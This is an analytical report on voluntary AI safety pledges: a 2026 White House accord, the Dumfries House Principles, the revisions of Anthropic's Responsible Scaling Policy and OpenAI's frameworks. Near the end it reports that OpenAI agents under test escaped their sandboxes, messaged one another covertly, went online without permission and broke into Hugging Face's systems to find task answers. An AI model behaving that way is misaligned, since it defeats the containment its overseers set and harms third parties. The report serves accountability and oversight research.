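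The accord, as reported, also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to abandon a model that a company cannot make safe. If an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the board committee should see that staff fix them, but no reported clause requires the company to stop training or selling the model in the meantime. The six signatories also made the Seoul promise, so in principle it still covers them. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them have since weakened or voided their own promises to pause.

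None of the texts includes a penalty. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts against companies for deceptive claims. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models", even though the signatories had just promised to let auditors in.

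### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are further from an enforceable promise than any of the government texts. After the King's meeting in September, participants worked out the wording in confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation. The principles include "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

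It is unclear which companies, if any, signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation names the same companies and Amazon, but only as employers of contributors. Neither list includes Meta or xAI, though both are incomplete.

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) still finds some value in the principles, because people could quote them back at the companies. This works best when the promises are specific. A critic could quote "prudence at the frontier" against almost any release, and the company could answer that it had been prudent. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice, which would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

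### What each text contains about its predecessor

The July 2023 commitments were the first in the series, so they had no predecessor to discuss. The White House mentioned them when it announced the September round, which it wrote in the headline summary "builds on commitments from seven top AI companies". The announcement doesn't answer any of the other three questions.

The Seoul text reproduces all eight White House commitments but does not refer to the earlier pledge. By May 2024 the first signatories had had ten months to act on those commitments, so the text could have included a sentence on their progress. The Seoul pledge added a deadline and a document that anyone could look for. Those changes would make sense if the earlier pledge had been too vague, but neither the companies nor the two governments wrote in the text that vagueness was the problem. The New Delhi promises covered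 new subjects, so the four questions hardly apply to them.

The 2026 accord is the hardest test of whether renewed pledges explain earlier lapses, because much had gone wrong by then. Mascellino, Duball and The Straits Times all describe its terms, and none of them reports any reference to the 2023 commitments or to Seoul. The executives' remarks they quote from the day of the signing do not mention either one. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Its four layers were new, but Meta had already made promises on testing and security in July 2023. Amodei spoke of "very real risks" and said that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion.

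Yet the accord does contain a plausible remedy for one weakness of the 2023 commitments, which was that nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. It provides for checks by an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. Its drafters may have had that weakness in mind, or they may equally have been responding to that summer's hacking incidents, which would explain the clause on unintended access. Because the accord includes no explanation of why the earlier commitments lapsed, readers cannot tell which, or judge whether the remedy fits the cause.

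The Ditchley Foundation's announcement of the Dumfries principles doesn't mention any earlier company pledge. It mentions the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, but only because the foundation hosted a preparatory discussion for it.

None of these texts, as published or as journalists have described them, explains why earlier pledges lapsed. For joint pledges, then, the complaint that companies renew their promises without explaining what happened to the old ones is largely right. Seoul is a partial exception because its signatories promised to explain future changes, though they did not look back at the 2023 pledges.

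### Bridge to law or substitute for it

Defenders of these pledges have often presented them as a first step. In September 2023 the White House called its commitments "an important bridge to government action", and for a time government action followed. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying primarily to the government.

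Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The voluntary commitments of 2023, which the order was supposed to follow, have lasted longer. PPC Land describes the review that Trump ordered in June 2026 as completing a full circle, but that review is voluntary for developers, whereas Biden's order imposed a duty on them.

The accord contains a weaker version of the same idea. According to Mascellino, the signatories accept in its text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they commit to them regardless. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to give the agreement legal force. But on the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’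 executive order and industry accord* (2026). Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

Some supporters value self-regulation for its own sake. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) said in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord charts a path towards a self-regulatory standard and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. His remark can be used to argue for self-regulation, since a statute could become outdated just as quickly, and companies can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. But companies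 can also revise a standard in their own favour without outside approval.

Critics doubt that the stopgap will ever end. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, accepts a role for soft law (rules without legal force) but warns that treating it as permanent could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments" and no enforceable accountability. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers are the only way to reduce the harm.

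The public seems closer to the critics' view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Reuters also noted that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation is a reason to want a checker whom neither the companies nor the White House chose, though it is not evidence that anyone softened the terms.

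The American record so far favours the critics on one point. More than three years after the first commitments, the federal government has replaced a short-lived reporting duty with voluntary arrangements. This does not show that the pledges delayed legislation, because Congress might have done no more without them, in which case they were better than nothing. The claim that a pledge is a bridge would be easier to test if the text set a date by which the government had to legislate or the companies had to report on what they had done, but none of the five pledges is known to include one.

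Britain may broker the next pledge. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "tipping point" and called for global cooperation on governing AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a plan. Burnham addressed it to nations, so it would apply to companies only if governments passed the duties on to them or companies agreed to a text of their own.

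## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 1 to version 3

No joint pledge is known to explain why an earlier one lapsed. A company that revises its own framework is better placed to explain, because it knows what its staff did and did not do. Anthropic has given such an explanation twice. When it issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four requirements it had not fully met. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it published a long assessment of what had and hadn't worked. These are the strongest counterexamples to the complaint that companies renew their pledges without discussing the old ones. But both accounts are weakest on the promise outsiders cared about most, which was to pause if safeguards fell behind.

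### Version 1.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the September 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that this commitment meant pausing development and deployment if the safeguards for the next capability level were not ready in time.

The policy also set detailed rules for testing. Staff had to repeat their evaluations every three months, or sooner if a model's "effective compute", which combines training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold. They had to use about 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that tests don't underrate it. They also had to leave a sixfold buffer so that the tests would give warning while models were still well short of a dangerous capability. A model that could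 copy itself and survive without human help would automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Because these rules were so exact, the company could easily fall short of them, and its staff could easily check whether it had.

### Version 2.0 and its list of shortfalls

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results on its update page alongside version 2.0.

| Rule in version 1.0 | Shortfall | Rule in version 2.0 |
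|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Evaluate every six months |
| Test autonomy with specified placeholder tasks | Staff used different tasks without first updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required | No tests specified in advance |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers | Match the effort expected of real adversaries; staff track any gaps |
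| Leave a sixfold buffer | Tests in one domain were not designed to establish it | Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results |

Anthropic judged that none of these problems had posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. Outsiders would probably never have discovered a three-day delay or a missing test technique, so the company was volunteering information that could embarrass it.

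Anthropic then relaxed three of the four rules. The fourth, on elicitation, became more demanding in practice because staff now had to record what their tests lacked. Anthropic's reasons for relaxing the others are plausible. The three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and a hurried test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a careful one that finishes late. The science of evaluation also could not support a precise buffer. Still, a company that simply found its rules inconvenient would have made much the same changes, and a three-day delay doesn't by itself call for doubling the interval.

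Other changes tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, whereas before it only had to run the prescribed tests. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. But a model's ability to copy itself and survive would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. For models under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to protect against distillation, in which a competitor trains a copy on the model's answers. It said these models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

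### The wider escape clause

Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause that let Anthropic set the whole policy aside. Williams and Freund give version 1.0's example of an "extreme emergency": a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI itself could help stop it.

Few people would expect to see a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, but the condition in version 2.0 could arise in ordinary competition, because it requires only a rival with a similar model and weaker protections. Anthropic promised that if it used the new clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

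The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven "most notable" changes in version 2.0. The wider escape clause is not among them, and the update page doesn't mention it either. Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay in its testing but did not list a change that made its central promise much weaker. Readers who knew to compare the new clause with the old one could find it in a footnote to the policy.

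### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also replaced its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It committed instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because it said dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Both the old and new commitments appear in the changelog, but only the new one appears in the shorter notice on the update page.

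Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. It changed only a footnote on which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard eight days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

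The company justified the change by arguing that it was guarding against large numbers of people getting an unfiltered model and using it to make weapons. It argued that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round the filters) that anyone could copy than through theft, and that very few employees were capable of stealing the model. For AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

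The argument has a gap, because a single successful thief could run the model with no filter or pass it on to others. Anthropic did not abandon the problem of insiders, though. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024 included an insider threat programme and a rule that no one person should have lasting access to the model's weights. The published explanation does not address whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it stood on 13 May. If it could, the change made little difference; otherwise, the company would have had to delay the release, use its escape clause or rewrite the footnote.

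### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of the document. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had originally hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards in time, encourage competitors to do the same, create agreement about risks as models reached each threshold, and get governments ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to build alone.

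Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. The need to meet ASL-3 had driven its work on classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The other two hopes had mostly failed. Anthropic concluded that the old policy could not continue unchanged because of ambiguous thresholds, hostile politics, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. The ambiguity had also weakened its case for asking others to act. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest of the report's five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

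Anthropic also said that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These reasons explain why a pause had become more likely, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic should no longer promise one. Anthropic already handled ambiguous tests by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. If a safeguard was impossible, the old policy required the company to stop until it became possible. The decision depends instead on an argument in the new policy's introduction, where Anthropic describes a "collective action problem": if one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

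A further reason was the company's incentive to find that its models had not reached a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from models with harmful goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement. In the meantime, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so readers got some of the same analysis.

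### What version 3.0 removed and added

The table is based mainly on the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Protection | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall short | Yes, subject to the escape clause | Only in certain competitive situations |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
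| Affirmative case on harmful goals | Required at AI R&D-4 | "Strong argument" recommended to the whole industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Report on the overall level of risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, though the goals are not binding |

Anthropic kept all the protections it already had but withdrew promises about future models. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and promises to raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

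Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for removing radiological and nuclear risks. It also gave none for removing its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but not as a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have stopped thinking these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe. The omission of cyber operations looks worse in hindsight, because Anthropic and OpenAI later reported that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems.

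The first addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to launch "moonshot" projects that might achieve unprecedented levels of security. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it has failed to reach it.

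The second addition was Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the same risk anyway, it must be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. Each report must also cover noteworthy changes from the practices described in the last one and any roadmap goals the company failed to meet. This comes close to a standing duty to answer the second of the four questions for a renewed pledge, which is what the company left undone. No known joint pledge contains anything similar.

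The third addition was a set of commitments that depend on competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.4, Anthropic sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
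- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match their level of protection or better it, and delay if necessary.
- One competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the list. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

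### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers pointed out that this wording could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified progress. That threshold is probably harder to reach, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

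Version 3.4 excluded another case from the threshold, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves itself ever faster, an idea Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both revisions narrowed the threshold as the company's models approached it. The stated reasons are coherent, and because Anthropic published redlines, anyone can check those reasons against the text.

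Most of the other changes affected oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly met a criticism by Williams and Freund, who had noted that independent review was required only under narrow conditions. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", a reason too brief for outsiders to assess. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, but it may restrict the full version to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. The company said that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

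Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the latest. The roadmap has changed since version 3.4. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company promised in an October update to produce a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

### The four questions applied to versions 2.0 and 3.0

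Version 2.0 explains the earlier policy's lapses well. Anthropic stated exactly what it had not done under that policy and changed the design in response. It gave causes for three of the four shortfalls, such as ambiguous wording and a schedule that was too tight, though not for the missing elicitation techniques. This account is more specific than anything in the joint pledges. But all four shortfalls were small, and the account covers only breaches of the old rules, not the decision to make those rules easier to suspend.

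The explanation for version 3.0 is less exact, though it concerns much larger matters. Anthropic named causes, but the failures it described were hopes that had not been met, because the commitments it was withdrawing had not yet applied. It said that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and it acknowledged in the policy that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. The announcement does not contain the word "pause". Readers who knew the old policy could work out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but those who read only the announcement might not have realised that it had made one.

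An executive put it more plainly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, openly discussed the loss of the pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he published on the day of the release as his own view and not the company's.

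Anthropic's record of changes is also least detailed for version 3.0, the largest revision. Its changelog has a full page or more on version 2.0 but only two sentences on version 3.0, with a link to the announcement. In May 2026 its update page offered a redline for every version since 2.2 except 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it had withdrawn. Without such a list, readers had to rely on outsiders such as Williams and Freund to learn that version 3.0 had dropped nuclear risks and the affirmative case.

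Version 3.0 is still a counterexample. Anthropic gave real causes for a major change when it made the change, and did so in its own name. It also redesigned the policy to fit those causes, though mostly by promising less. The two revisions show that a company can explain itself voluntarily, and that it can give an honest explanation while omitting the most damaging fact.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

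Karnofsky's defence is that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. According to Williams and Freund, he says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

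Critics object to the word "implied". One says that Anthropic employees stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in reply to complaints that Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Others say that people relied on the promise to pause when choosing jobs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes the revision as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up post, he says that the revision broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

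Defenders reply that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and that critics have given few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The two sides also disagree about what a commitment is. Critics argue that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can drop a condition whenever it becomes inconvenient. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the "then" from an if-then commitment. Defenders see the policy mainly as a way to build agreement that would lead to regulation, so they think it made sense to change course once regulation looked unlikely.

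Karnofsky is right that the text made the promise conditional, although the condition in version 1.0 was so extreme that most readers could reasonably ignore it. The evidence favours the critics on what people were entitled to believe. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models, and did not list the wider escape clause among its notable changes in 2024. In version 3.4, Anthropic says the old policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is incompatible with the escape clause Karnofsky relies on.

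Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They describe three choices the company had, and prefer the third. It could retain the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could retain the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

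They also think the change has drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but justified going ahead anyway would not have the same effect. Other companies might also retreat from their commitments without adopting the new reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

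### The November 2026 threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The statement appeared in an amendment to the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the text changed:

- 26 October: Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
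- 2 November: It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 10 November: It had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, partly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold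 (9 × 9) in a doubled one. To judge whether the rate has doubled, Anthropic must compare its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

Anthropic met the threshold the second way, by expectation. The day before the filing, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had redacted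 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Zinner adds that the filing does not specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Meeting the threshold brings the following plans and duties into play.

| Plan or duty | Does the November statement trigger it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund and complete "moonshot" security projects | Yes, no deadline | Launched by April; completion not established |
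| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Yes, no deadline | Completion not established |
| Assess models' alignment systematically | Yes, no deadline | Completion not established |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | Yes, no deadline | Met in October for biological weapons filters |
| Publish Risk Reports on this work, with outside review | Yes, in the normal cycle | Next report due by February 2027 |
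| Publish an analysis within 30 days | Only if Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Would fall due on 10 December if the finding came with the statement |
| Delay development or deployment | Only in certain competitive situations | No delay under this clause established |

On this evidence, Anthropic has not broken any duty, because the plans have no deadline. Only one of the first four is known to be complete, and even for that one, the policy covers safeguards in general, while Anthropic made its comparison on biological weapons filters.

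The stricter duties are worded differently from the threshold. Anthropic can meet the threshold through its overall pace, but it must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold. Because the November statement was about expected progress, not an existing model, the company can say that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model. The separate plan to publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" has no such condition, so the next report will show which reading Anthropic follows. The duty to delay is broader because it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it would apply only if Anthropic had either clear evidence that no competitor was close behind or strong evidence that all of them were safe.

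Under version 2.2, meeting this threshold could have had much heavier consequences. Williams and Freund note that the threshold in version 3.0 began as Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5, which required safeguards beyond ASL-3. If Anthropic had judged that a model met the threshold before those safeguards were in place, it would have had to pause or invoke the escape clause. It might have avoided that judgement, because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the new one can rest on a forecast. Still, the old policy would have required security against hostile states at this threshold, and the new policy only recommends it.

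By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. On 30 November, Amodei announced several voluntary steps in addition to the pause in general release. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise, which the company is adopting "as an experiment", and finds it hopelessly inadequate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

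Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The delay to the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind these figures slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait matters more than the training delay, even though it is less conspicuous.

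Nothing in the policy is known to have required these steps. They partly support Karnofsky's view, because the company slowed down without a rule forcing it to. They also give outsiders less to rely on than the policy does, because changing the policy requires board approval and a changelog entry. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise the new steps over time, but until it does, neither requirement clearly applies to a decision to shorten the 14 days or end the experiment.

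## Changed and missed promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Four of Anthropic's main competitors have adopted frameworks modelled on its policy, but none seems to have published anything like Anthropic's 2024 list of shortfalls. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it described in detail how its models had broken into another company's systems. But it treated the break-in as an accident and did not connect it to any promise it had made.

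The table shows the latest known version of each framework.

| Company | First framework | In force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023, labelled a beta | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (8 April 2026) |
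| xAI | February 2025, labelled a draft | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 June 2026) |

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how people can control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this research over the next four years. This pledge should have been easy to check because, unlike most safety pledges, it contained a number.

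The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The same people said it had never been clear how the company would count the 20%, for example whether it would spread the computing power evenly over the four years.

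OpenAI disputes that it ever made the promise to one team. In a letter to US senators in July 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had offered the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and "safety work" is a much wider category that could include filters on an ordinary chatbot.

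OpenAI has apparently never published how much computing power it has used toward the promise, under either reading. The four years run until July 2027, so the promise is not formally overdue, and a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023 would be a small part of what it has now. Publishing a single figure could settle the matter. OpenAI instead offered the wider reading after the team had gone and presented it as the original meaning, so it had no lapse to explain.

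### The Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2025

In the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if safeguards brought the risk to medium or below, and it would stop developing a model whose risk it could not bring below critical.

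Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

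OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion as a risk category. In the beta version, the critical level covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. OpenAI said such risks did not meet its new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The subject returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's compliance with California and European rules and includes "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risks. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new document, so the older framework remains in force.

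OpenAI announced the removal of persuasion, but its list of changes did not mention that it had also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models (versions given further training for a particular purpose). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed this out in April 2025. As with Anthropic's wider escape clause of 2024, readers could find the change only by comparing the old and new texts.

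Version 2 also has an escape clause. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The duty to acknowledge the change is valuable because it would show outsiders when OpenAI was using the clause. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions.

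The announcement gives reasons for the new design, such as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, but does not review how well the company had followed the old one. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It mainly objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

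### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had built only for internal research.

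Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the AI agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left messages for one another in a shared software service, found ways onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers.

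OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** Security staff opened an incident after the shared service failed. They closed one route and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response did not know how significant the messages were. Testing resumed.
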